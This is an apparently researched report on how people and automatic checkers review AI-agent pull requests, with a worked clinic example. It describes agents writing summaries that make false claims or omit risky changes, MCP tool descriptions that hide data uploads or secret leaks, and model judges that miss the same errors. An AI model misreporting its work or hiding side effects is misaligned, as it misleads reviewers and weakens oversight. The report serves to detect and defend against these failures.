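In the largest study, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

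Two smaller laboratory studies did find effects. Huang and colleagues tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed PRs. The students accepted PRs labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but those PRs were attributed to an automated repair tool from before the era of language models. Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair generated code. Those who knew that a language model had written it did more of some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures.

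The difference may come from the task. The students in Tang and colleagues' study had to work on the code, so the label could change how they worked. The developers in Singh and colleagues' study only had to say yes or no. Approving a PR is closer to the second task, so there is reason to doubt that a label alone will make approvals more careful. But failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and a real PR also gives reviewers other clues about its author, such as a name they recognise, and someone to question.

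The result on complexity is more worrying, because reviewers are most likely to want a generated explanation when a change is complicated, which is also when they are most likely to accept a mistake.

### What reviewers say about AI help

The most recent and by far the largest survey is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, then collected 2,590 usable survey responses between 29 July and 21 August 2026. They do not name the company, but it is almost certainly Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work and the fourth did the study as an intern. 82 percent of respondents had used AI for review themselves, and most of those used it at least half the time.

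Among the 996 people who described how they used AI in review, the most common use was to understand the PR and guide their reading (79 percent), ahead of discussing review comments (67 percent). Interviewees asked for summaries and line-by-line walkthroughs more often when a PR was large or complex or when they did not know that part of the code. The developers at WirelessCar had the same preference. If Singh and colleagues' result carries over to PRs, people use generated explanations when they are least able to catch an error.

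Of the respondents, 78 percent said AI had made their reviews better and 4 percent said worse, while 68 percent said it had made them faster and 11 percent said slower. But 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, and 54 percent said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. These answers can all be true, since a tool can catch many small mistakes and still lead a reviewer to read less of the diff.

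Newman and colleagues summarise the most severe difficulties with AI review tools as inaccurate or incomplete comments, over-long comments, authors who ignored or distrusted the comments, and over-reliance. Participants offered helpful strategies for all of these except over-reliance. A few interviewees avoided letting agents review for them because they feared losing their understanding of the code. One hesitated to let his review agent run every day without him because, he said, code review was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Others were still working out how closely they needed to read.

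Some reviewers no longer read every comment they send. Of the 996 people who described their AI use, 23 percent said they had AI-generated comments posted automatically and unchanged. Of the 1,202 people asked about receiving AI comments, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Someone therefore usually checks these comments, but often it is the recipient rather than the sender. Code authors can also rely too much on AI comments. One interviewee described authors introducing new problems by following comments that seemed sensible but were wrong.

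In the same survey, 47 percent of respondents said missing context in PR descriptions had become rarer since AI-assisted authoring arrived, while 20 percent said it had become more common. Yet 42 percent said they now spent extra time on poorly explained PRs more often than before, and 25 percent said they did so less often. Almost half (49 percent) said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said it had become less common.

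The interviews suggest a way to reconcile these answers. Some interviewees thought more PRs have descriptions because of AI, but complained that the descriptions often omit why the author made the change. A description can therefore provide context that older PRs lacked without answering the reviewer's question. Asking the author may not help if they have not read the code either. One interviewee also noted that AI-generated text becomes outdated as the change develops.

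People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of PRs than those who did not. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools, so the difference does not show that the tools create work.

The survey covers one company whose staff have unusually wide access to AI. About 9 percent of the people invited responded, and they may have had stronger views than their colleagues. In all the answers about quality and speed, reviewers were judging their own work.

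### What reviewers say about agent-authored PRs

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about the PRs themselves, asking each person matching questions about PRs from human developers and PRs generated mainly by AI. When asked directly, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for agent-authored PRs, 27.6 percent said about the same amount, and 11.3 percent said less.

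| What respondents reported | Human-authored PRs | Agent-authored PRs |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve mainly because they had reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval while part of the change stayed uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
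| Would approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Respondents ran or inspected tests more often for agent-authored PRs but were less willing to treat those tests as a reason to approve. If an agent misinterprets a task, the same mistake can appear in both the code and its test. For example, if the clinic's agent applies the five-guess limit to each browser session, its test may pass even though an attacker can get five more guesses by starting a new session.

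Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. Understanding the intent from the description came first on average for human-authored PRs but fourth for agent-authored PRs, behind working through complicated logic, checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code. Running the code ranked higher for agent-authored PRs than for human-authored ones. These rankings are relative, so they do not show that anyone spent less time on the description or more time on the review as a whole.

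Respondents also wanted different information at the start of agent-authored PRs than of human-authored ones. The share who chose a clear statement of intent as one of the most useful items fell from 70.3 percent for human-authored PRs to 47.7 percent for agent-authored ones. More wanted to know which parts an AI had generated and which a person had edited (35.6 percent, compared with 11.7 percent), and more wanted an explicit statement that someone could explain and maintain the change (33.9 percent, compared with 16.3 percent).

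Together, the two surveys suggest that reviewers may distrust what an agent writes about its own PR while using their own AI tools to understand the same PR. That would be reasonable if the reviewer's tool worked only from the code. But if the tool also reads the PR description, as Copilot's code reviewer can, it may repeat a false claim from the description in a summary that the reviewer trusts more.

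The survey probably exaggerates the difference between agent-authored and human-authored PRs. Each respondent answered questions about both, which made the comparison obvious, and one open question was about what makes agent-authored PRs harder to approve. Even so, 35.2 percent said they initially trusted agent-authored PRs at least as much as human-authored ones, and about half gave the same main reason for approving either kind. For complicated logic, respondents reported using about as many kinds of check on agent-authored PRs (2.9 on average) as on human-authored ones (3.0). But with agent-authored PRs, they reported asking the person behind the change fewer questions and doing more work on the code and tests.

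Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* how reviewers decide whether a PR deserves their time. The paper also has 239 respondents from 31 countries, so it almost certainly draws on the same survey and cannot independently confirm the results. Respondents did not reject PRs just because an AI had written them. They were willing to review an agent-written PR if it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who answered questions and would maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them, and a polished description can hide that work until the reviewer starts asking questions.

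### How much human review the records contain

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines human review in AIDev, the same collection of agents' PRs that Gong and colleagues used. Of 33,596 agent-authored PRs, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, 22.7 percent had comments only from AI agents, and 15.9 percent had at least one comment from a person.

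The real share of PRs with human review is higher. Duma and colleagues counted every PR without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer can read a diff and approve it without commenting. They also seem to have counted only general discussion comments. Their total of 39,122 equals the number of such comments that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports for the same 33,596 PRs. The dataset also contains 28,875 review records and 26,868 review comments. After removing bots and empty entries from all three groups, Watanabe and colleagues found feedback on 7,408 PRs, or 22 percent. The empty entries may include approvals without comments, so even 22 percent is probably too low.

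Comparing agent-authored PRs with human-authored ones is more informative, because the gaps in the records affect both. Duma and colleagues made this comparison in repositories that contain both kinds.

| | Agent-authored PRs | Human-authored PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of PRs | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one comment from a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of reviewed PRs | 8.1% | 25.2% |
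| Instructions to an AI agent, as a share of human comments | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Direct review, as a share of human comments | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People commented on almost the same share of agent-authored and human-authored PRs, so these records do not show that maintainers ignore agents' work. The content of the comments differed, and about a quarter of people's comments on agent-authored PRs told an agent what to do, such as fixing a failed check. The published counts work out to an average of 0.43 direct review comments per agent-authored PR and 0.74 per human-authored PR.

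That gap may overstate the difference in scrutiny. The "direct review" category includes short remarks such as "done" and "thanks", some of which may be a human author's own replies. People can also read carefully before instructing an agent. For example, a maintainer who tells the agent to apply the login limit to the mobile route has found an omission, but the researchers' rules would probably classify the comment as steering. The researchers also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

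Rahman and colleagues cite another repository study that gives a different impression. In that study, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or that the agent needed several attempts to follow one instruction. Neither study measured how many defects the reviewers found.

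Speed is a stronger sign that many approvals involve little reading on GitHub. Half of the completed Codex PRs in Watanabe and colleagues' data were merged or closed within about a minute of opening, which is too little time to check a sizeable diff against its description. But the person who gave Codex the task may have read the diff in Codex's own interface before it opened the PR, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read it.

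### Description style, response and merging

Watanabe and colleagues also compared how five agents write their descriptions and how people respond. They measured features such as length, headings, lists, code blocks and polite phrases, but not whether the descriptions were true.

| Agent | Typical description and change | Merged | Median time to merge or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists, small changes | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
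| Cursor | Mostly plain, polite prose | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long text with emojis, large changes | 59.0% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, many separate commits | 53.8% | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | Long text with many code blocks, large changes | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The study concludes that PRs with more structured descriptions tend to get faster responses and be completed sooner. The evidence is weak because Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Codex also made smaller changes in few commits, and people may use it for different tasks. Any of these could explain why its PRs merged quickly. Cursor's descriptions were mostly unstructured and drew the highest share of negative comments, yet its PRs had the second-highest merge rate and the second-shortest time.

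The link with first responses is especially weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's effect on the time to the first comment was 0.018. Its effect on the time to completion was much larger, at 0.325, but a project's habits and the difficulty of the task also affect that time. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the results do not establish cause and effect, and that structured descriptions may accompany simpler changes or better code.

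To isolate the effect of style, researchers could give reviewers the same PR with the same claims, either in plain paragraphs or under headings. They could also test a tidy description that contains a false claim. Headings are useful if they help people read faster without checking less, but a high merge rate is a bad sign if headings make false claims more convincing.

### Where the evidence disagrees

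Reviewers report being much more cautious about agents' PRs than GitHub records suggest. Most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they required more evidence for these PRs. But in the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, people commented on agents' and humans' PRs at nearly the same rate and left fewer direct review comments on the agents' PRs.

Part of the gap comes from who and what the researchers counted. Rahman and colleagues recruited some of their respondents from people who had posted at least one review comment in AIDev projects. Their survey therefore represents people who take part in reviews, while the repository counts also include PRs on which nobody commented. Reviewers can also do the checks that respondents said they used more, such as running tests, without leaving a comment on GitHub. The agent-authored PRs in AIDev are more than a year old, and reviewers'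 habits may have changed since then. Still, reviewers may block uncertain changes less often than they say they would, because blocking a change at work delays a colleague.

Beliefs about quality are also hard to reconcile with the experiments. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 78 percent thought AI had improved their reviews and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. Tufano and colleagues measured no saving in time and no increase in serious defects found. Newer tools may be better. But the experts in Tufano and colleagues' study found more minor issues. Reviewers rarely learn which serious defects they missed, so those who find more issues of any kind have good reason to feel that the review has improved.

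Laboratory conditions could distort the results in either direction. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Participants in an experiment usually have no colleague waiting for an approval, and they know they are being studied, so they may check an AI's output more carefully than they would on a busy day at work. But they often don't know the code and face no consequences for approving a mistake, so they could also be less careful than a maintainer who will have to fix it.

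Researchers cannot tell from merge records whether reviewers notice false descriptions, even for the mismatched PRs that Gong and colleagues flagged, because a project can merge a good or bad change whether or not its description is true. To count the false descriptions that reviewers notice, researchers must know in advance which claims are false.

Rahman and colleagues propose experiments that compare a bare AI label with evidence tied to the project and measure defects found, review time and reliance on generated tests. A similar experiment could test the summary itself. Four groups of reviewers could get the same clinic PR, which adds a login limit to the website but not to the mobile route, and weakens a permission check. One group would read an accurate summary, the second a summary with the false claim that the limit covers all login routes, and the third a summary that omits the permission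 change. The fourth would have only the diff. Comparing how many reviewers in each group find the unprotected mobile route and the weakened check would measure the effects of the false claim and the omission. For diagrams, researchers could remove the arrow that links the backup job to the storage company and count how many security engineers still ask where the backups go.

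## Using automatic checks to find mismatches before a person reads

A program can compare a summary or diagram with the code before a reviewer opens it. The checks range from looking up facts such as file names to having a language model judge whether a sentence is true of the code. The model can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent that wrote the sentence. Mechanical checks, such as the file-name lookups, should run first because they take almost no compute and are rarely wrong.

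### File names and test runs

If the clinic's agent writes that it added `login_limit_test.py`, a short script can check whether that file is in the list of changed files. If it isn't, the claim is false. The script can also list changed files that the summary doesn't mention, perhaps only those with security-related names. Gong and colleagues' score includes a rougher version of this check, which compares only the kinds of file.

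A script can also confirm that the test log belongs to the latest commit and count the failed and skipped tests. Git gives each commit a unique identifier, so the script only has to compare the one in the log with the latest commit's. The log should come from the project's own test system, not from the agent.

### Comparing proposed services with the code

A diagram check can start from a dependency graph, which shows which parts of the code use which others. A conventional program extracts the graph from the code, then searches it for each component and flow in the diagram. Silva, Sousa Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Validation of LLM-Generated Microservice Decompositions Using Source-Code Dependencies*, used a similar check on proposals to split a large program into microservices. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the proposals from the requirements of two Java applications, PetClinic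 and Bookstore, without seeing the code.

The researchers first used a parser to read the source code and build a graph of the dependencies between classes, the building blocks of a Java program. They then assigned each class to one of the proposed services, using names where possible and their own judgement where the names were ambiguous. Finally, a program counted the dependencies that stayed inside one service. If E is the set of dependencies and s(a) is the service that contains class a, the score is

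preserved = |{(a, b) ∈ E : s(a) = s(b)}| / |E|

The proposals preserved 68.0 percent of dependencies in PetClinic and 83.3 percent in Bookstore. In one PetClinic dependency that wasn't preserved, the class that handles requests about pets uses the class that retrieves owners' records, but the model put them in different services. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since services can call each other. The score estimates how much work the split would take, not how accurate the proposal is.

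Incomplete matching can distort such a score. One of the two Bookstore proposals had no service for the 13 classes that handle authentication. This hid 18 dependencies that would have crossed a boundary, so the proposal appeared to preserve 83.2 percent of dependencies, compared with 77.4 percent for the other. When Silva and colleagues compared only the classes that both proposals covered, the scores were identical. The final 83.3 percent leaves out the authentication code, which a security engineer would especially want to check. A diagram checker needs to report the parts it could not match as well as a score.

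To check a security diagram, the program would have to compare the arrows with the dependencies between services and find any that appear in only one of the two. It would need deployment files and settings as well as code, from every repository in the system. Even then, an arrow with no match in the graph might be correct, because static analysis misses some connections that frameworks make. Silva and colleagues had to correct a few of these connections by hand. A person would still have to confirm the trust boundaries.

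For a PR summary, a program could build the graph before and after the change and list the new dependencies. If the clinic's PR connects the booking service to an outside billing company, the list would include that connection even if the summary doesn't.

### Checking a diagram one message at a time

In *MCeT*, Ahmed, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that uses a language model to compare sequence diagrams with written requirements. They first gave the model the whole diagram and all the requirements and asked it to find problems. It found only 34 percent of the problems that experienced engineers had recorded.

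MCeT keeps that check and adds two narrower ones. It splits the diagram into single messages, such as "browser requests free times from booking service", and has the model check whether each one fits the requirements. It also splits the requirements into statements with one action each and has the model check whether the diagram shows each action. For every check, the tool collects five answers and keeps the problems that appear in at least half of them. In a final cross-check, the model discards any problem reported with a message or the whole diagram if it conflicts with a requirement the model has already marked as met.

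Ahmed and colleagues tested MCeT with GPT-4o-mini on 76 diagrams, and two of MCeT's creators judged whether the problems it reported were real. GPT-3.5 had drawn the diagrams from industrial requirements, some of which researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete.

| Check | Problems reported | Real problems | Precision | Share of engineers' problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram | 134 | 78 | 58% | 34% |
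| Each message | 505 | 254 | 50% | 32% |
| Each requirement | 885 | 764 | 86% | 59% |
| All three | 1,524 | 1,096 | 72% | 68% |
| All three, after the cross-check | 1,155 | 938 | 81% | 65% |

To find missing messages, a tool has to check each requirement, because checking each message covers only the messages that are present. A tool for PR summaries would also need to check in both directions, comparing each sentence with the diff to find false claims and each change in the diff with the summary to find omissions.

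The cross-check removed 211 false complaints but also 158 real ones. In one diagram, the message "navigate to the website" went from the patient back to the patient. The message check caught this, but the tool discarded the complaint because the requirement check had found the right words in the diagram and passed it. A misdirected arrow matters in a security diagram, so a team might skip the cross-check for flows that cross a trust boundary. Ahmed and colleagues recommend using the unfiltered list of complaints when missing a real problem would have serious consequences, as in safety-critical systems.

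Even after the cross-check, MCeT reported about 15 problems per diagram, many of them repeats. According to the published counts, 547 of the 938 reports of real problems described 88 problems that the engineers had already recorded. A reviewer would need the tool to group the repeats.

MCeT compares a diagram with the system's requirements, so it can pass a diagram that matches the requirements but not the code. To check a security diagram, it would need to read data-flow diagrams and compare them with a list of components and flows taken from the code and settings, rather than with the requirements. To check a PR summary, it would need a list of the individual changes in the diff.

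### Comparing a tool's description with its code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools, and MCP servers are the programs that offer those tools. An agent chooses a tool by its written description and usually cannot see the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built a program called DCIChecker to test whether the descriptions are true. It works in four steps:

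1. It finds each tool in the server's Python code and extracts the description.
2. It collects the function that starts the tool, the project's own functions that it calls, up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network.
3. It asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and code are consistent and, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent.
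4. If the two answers differ, another prompt compares the reasons for each and decides.

DCIChecker prompts the model about both consistency and inconsistency because the wording of a prompt can influence the answer. The researchers hand-labelled 200 descriptions that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Asking only about consistency gave a precision of 96 percent but a recall of 47 percent. Asking only about inconsistency found every mismatch, but precision fell to 79 percent. The full method had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 97.5 percent.

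That figure overstates the recall to expect in ordinary use, because half the sample was flagged tools. In the full collection, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 17,030 tools with usable descriptions and passed 15,123. If 4 percent of the flags were wrong and 2.5 percent of the passed tools were misses, as in the sample, it found about 1,831 real mismatches and missed about 378, a recall of about 83 percent. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only five misses among the 200 passed tools in the sample.

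About a quarter of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found were side effects that the description left out. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as only repeating a message, but it added a secret key to its reply. Security reviewers most need a checker to find omissions like these, but conventional security scanners such as Semgrep and Bandit are not designed to do so. Semgrep flagged only 5 of the 197 confirmed mismatches, and Bandit flagged only 34.

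DCIChecker compares a description with one version of the code, but a PR summary describes the difference between two versions. To check summaries, it would need both versions and a way to split the text into separate claims. It would also need the test log and the original request to check claims about testing and intent.

For a diagram, DCIChecker could treat each arrow as a short description, such as "the backup job sends patient records to the storage company", and collect the code at both ends. It would miss many flows between services because it is limited to three calls within one project.

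### How well models catch false commit messages

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind of checking in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*. They took commit messages from established open-source projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce errors into some of them. The final collection had 32,160 original messages and 19,967 altered ones. Six openly available models then judged whether each message matched its diff.

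The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20B, caught 79.9 percent of the altered messages and wrongly flagged 10.9 percent of the originals. The paper's summary seems to have swapped the two groups. It states that the models were better at catching altered messages than at accepting originals, but the results for each type of error add up to 79.9 percent of altered messages caught.

| Error in the message | Caught by gpt-oss-20B | Caught by Kimi-K2 |
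|---|---|---|
| Claims an extra change that never happened | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Names the wrong file | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Names the wrong component | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Names the wrong function | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Leaves out a significant change | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Gives the wrong action, such as "add" for "remove" | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| Gives the wrong purpose | 52.2% | 67.4% |

Kimi-K2 caught more altered messages overall, but it wrongly flagged 17.3 percent of the originals. Both models missed about a tenth of the wrong file names. A script that compares names with the diff would catch these errors, which is a good reason not to use a model for work that a simpler program can do.

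False claims about a change's purpose were the hardest to catch because the diff often doesn't show why someone made the change. In one case, the developer had removed a debugging line because it could cause a fault. The altered message gave the reason as "improved monitoring", and gpt-oss-20B accepted it with all four prompt styles.

Current models may do better, but in some ways the test was easier than checking PR summaries. The messages averaged only 85 characters. Zhang and colleagues also kept an altered message only if Claude Sonnet 4 could tell it apart from the original and from its own description of the diff, which probably removed many subtle errors.

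### Why most alarms can be false

When few summaries are wrong, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 summaries are wrong, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the correct ones. It would flag 180 wrong summaries and 980 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 180 | 20 | 200 |
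| Sound summaries | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All summaries | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are right, or about 16 percent. In general, if p is the share of summaries that are wrong, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of sound summaries it flags, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With gpt-oss-20B's rates, precision would be about 13 percent. Raising the example detector's recall from 90 to 100 percent would increase its precision only to 17 percent. Cutting its false-alarm rate, f, from 10 to 1 percent would increase precision to 65 percent. A team that wants trustworthy alarms therefore gains more by reducing false alarms than by raising recall. For instance, it could make the tool support each alarm with evidence, as Anthropic requires of its review agents.

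At five minutes each, the 1,160 alarms would take about 97 hours to check, and 82 of those hours would go to sound summaries. Reviewers who see more than five false alarms for every real one will probably begin to dismiss alarms quickly, including real ones. They may also read the 8,840 summaries without an alarm less carefully. Only 20 of those are wrong, but their errors are likely to be hard to spot, such as a false account of the change's purpose.

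Ranking alarms by security impact lets reviewers see the most serious mistakes while they are still paying attention. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 PRs change logins, permissions, secrets or data sent outside the company. If the error rates are the same for these PRs, the detector flags 58 of them, nine correctly. Precision is still about 16 percent, but a security team can check 58 alarms properly. The other 1,102 alarms can appear as notes that don't block approval.

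The checker should rank mismatches using the code, because a summary that omits a change to the permission check makes the pull request look harmless. It could start with the names of changed files, but a list of sensitive operations like the one DCIChecker collects would be better. With such a list, it would rank an undisclosed upload of patient records above a wrong function name in a test.

### Whether a second model helps

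A model may fail to notice its own mistakes, so there is a case for using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much more often answers were correct after a checker had filtered them. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. It shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

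*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used material closer to PRs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent.

The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than the original model. The records of the same-model reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was doubtful.

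A second model may miss the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Song cites the paper's finding that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

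n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is about 1.4 for these three. In this test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Their errors had much less in common with those of small open models, but the small models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models gave more independent evidence, but the larger group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the original three.

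Even a different kind of checker may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated too.

Those experiments did not involve code changes, but Zhang and colleagues' results show the same pattern in commit messages. All six models missed the same 1,272 altered messages. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed only about 19 of the same messages. Some messages were probably harder for every model, and the researchers' hand-checked sample suggests that about 330 of the 19,967 altered messages may still have been accurate. Neither explanation makes the models' agreement stronger evidence that a message is accurate.

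A second model is more useful for finding possible errors than for confirming that a summary is correct. If it reports a contradiction, the reviewer can check the lines in question. If it finds nothing, that is weaker evidence than two independent checks would give, because both models can miss the same error. The second model should read the code before it sees the agent's description, so that it has a chance to notice changes the description leaves out. A team can test a pair of models by planting errors in its own past pull requests and counting how many both models miss.

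## Reviewing a summary and a diagram by hand, step by step

Automatic checks can establish whether a file changed or a test ran, but a person has to judge whether the code supports the rest of a summary or diagram. A reviewer can do this in the eight steps below. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind these steps, mostly on related tasks, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure.

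| Step | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at the file list and the security-sensitive files | See the change before reading an account of it | Experiments on related questions |
| 2. Split the summary into separate claims | Keep a true half-sentence from hiding a false one | Analogy with automatic checkers |
| 3. Find an evidence link for each claim | Catch false and unsupported claims | Indirect result from one experiment, practitioners' advice |
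| 4. Go back from the diff to the summary | Catch omissions | Analogy with automatic checkers |
| 5. Trace each flow across a trust boundary from both ends | Catch missing arrows and controls | Recommended only |
| 6. Mark what remains unknown | Keep guesses out of the approval | Recommended only |
| 7. Ask a named person to answer for it | Settle intent and facts outside the code | Surveys of what reviewers want |
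| 8. Approve, return or escalate | Give each problem to someone who can fix it | Recommended only |

### An example pull request

Suppose the clinic's agent opens a PR called "Add invoice export". Staff choose a month, and the billing service sends them a file of that month's invoices. It also saves a copy in the clinic's file store, which an outside storage company runs. The summary makes six claims:

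> This pull request adds an endpoint that exports a month's invoices as a CSV file. Only billing staff can use it. The file leaves out diagnosis codes. The endpoint records every export in the audit log and limits each user to ten exports an hour. Saving the copy to the file store works end to end.

An endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests, and CSV is a plain-text format for spreadsheets. The diff covers nine files, which GitHub lists alphabetically.

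| File | Changed lines |
|---|---|
| `config/limits.test.yaml` | 3 |
| `docs/export.md` | 64 |
| `src/billing/columns.py` | 22 |
| `src/billing/export.py` | 118 |
| `src/routes.py` | 4 |
| `storage/policy.yaml` | 2 |
| `tests/fixtures/invoices.json` | 340 |
| `tests/integration/test_export_storage.py` | 71 |
| `tests/unit/test_export.py` | 136 |

### Start with the files

The reviewer opens the diff before the description and looks for file names that suggest logins, permissions, secrets, storage or network settings. The two changed lines in `storage/policy.yaml` replace a rule that let the billing service read and write files in the folder `invoices/`. The new rule has an asterisk in place of the folder name, so it covers the whole file store. The reviewer notes the change.

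Unless reviewers deliberately choose which files to examine, the order on the screen tends to affect which ones get their attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. The odds of finding a bug that denied a discount to qualifying customers were 64 percent lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other bug, which overcharged customers for shipping to the UK.

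Project records show a weaker pattern. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 PRs with more than one file. Developers later changed 56.7 percent of files in first position while fixing a bug, compared with 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth. Alphabetical order groups files by type, so reviewers' attention may not explain the difference. With each extra file in a PR, the odds that any one file received a comment also fell by about 8.7 percent, so ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60 percent.

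Reviewing the files in a better order may help. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites an evaluation in which 29 expert reviewers left 23 percent more comments when a program reordered the files. But more comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs. In the records that Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied, files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix.

Looking for security problems from the start probably matters more than the exact order. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line change with two flaws. The code wrote a user's password to a log file after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

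| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems (41 people) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35 people) | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the change (41 people) | 46% | 68% |

The last figure is recalculated from the published counts. Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold, and neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. This instruction has the strongest evidence of any part of the procedure and takes almost no effort to follow. Still, more than half of the people looking for security problems missed the logged password.

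### When to read the summary

None of these experiments included a generated summary, so the advice to read it after the sensitive files is an inference. The worry is that reading the summary first will determine what the reviewer looks for. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) ran small usability tests of a tool that led reviewers through a change using the code author's comments. Nobody skipped any of the changes, but the researchers noted that the guide could bias the reviewer's own comments. They had only three participants in each early round and did not measure bias.

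Developers themselves often want an overview first. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 practitioners to design a way of reviewing large changes by agents. The result has three levels:

- **Overview:** The reviewer sees the whole change through architecture diagrams, data-flow diagrams or a generated walkthrough.
- **File analysis:** Each file has a risk rating, which is higher for files that people have rarely changed. An AI "judge" marks possible problems in red or yellow.
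- **Code snippets:** The reviewer reads the code in chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of changes that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests.

The researchers then showed 43 practitioners a video of a prototype. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 3.50 for the overview, 3.69 for file analysis and 3.91 for the chunks, and 63 percent expected the tool to reduce their review effort. These are opinions based on a video, and nobody measured how many defects reviewers found with the prototype. JetBrains, which sells coding tools, took part in the study.

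The clinic's reviewer can combine the two approaches by checking the file list and sensitive files first, then using the overview to plan the rest. A rating based on how rarely a file changes would probably flag the storage policy, and it doesn't depend on the agent's description. The judge's colours need more caution because they come from a language model. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the colours can direct the reviewer's attention but should not replace the reviewer's decision.

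Before reading the summary closely, the reviewer can apply three quick checks that Gong and colleagues recommend:

1. The diff is not empty.
2. The description is not too brief for the amount of changed code.
3. The description has no template markers, such as "[WIP]" or "[Failed]", and no generic phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

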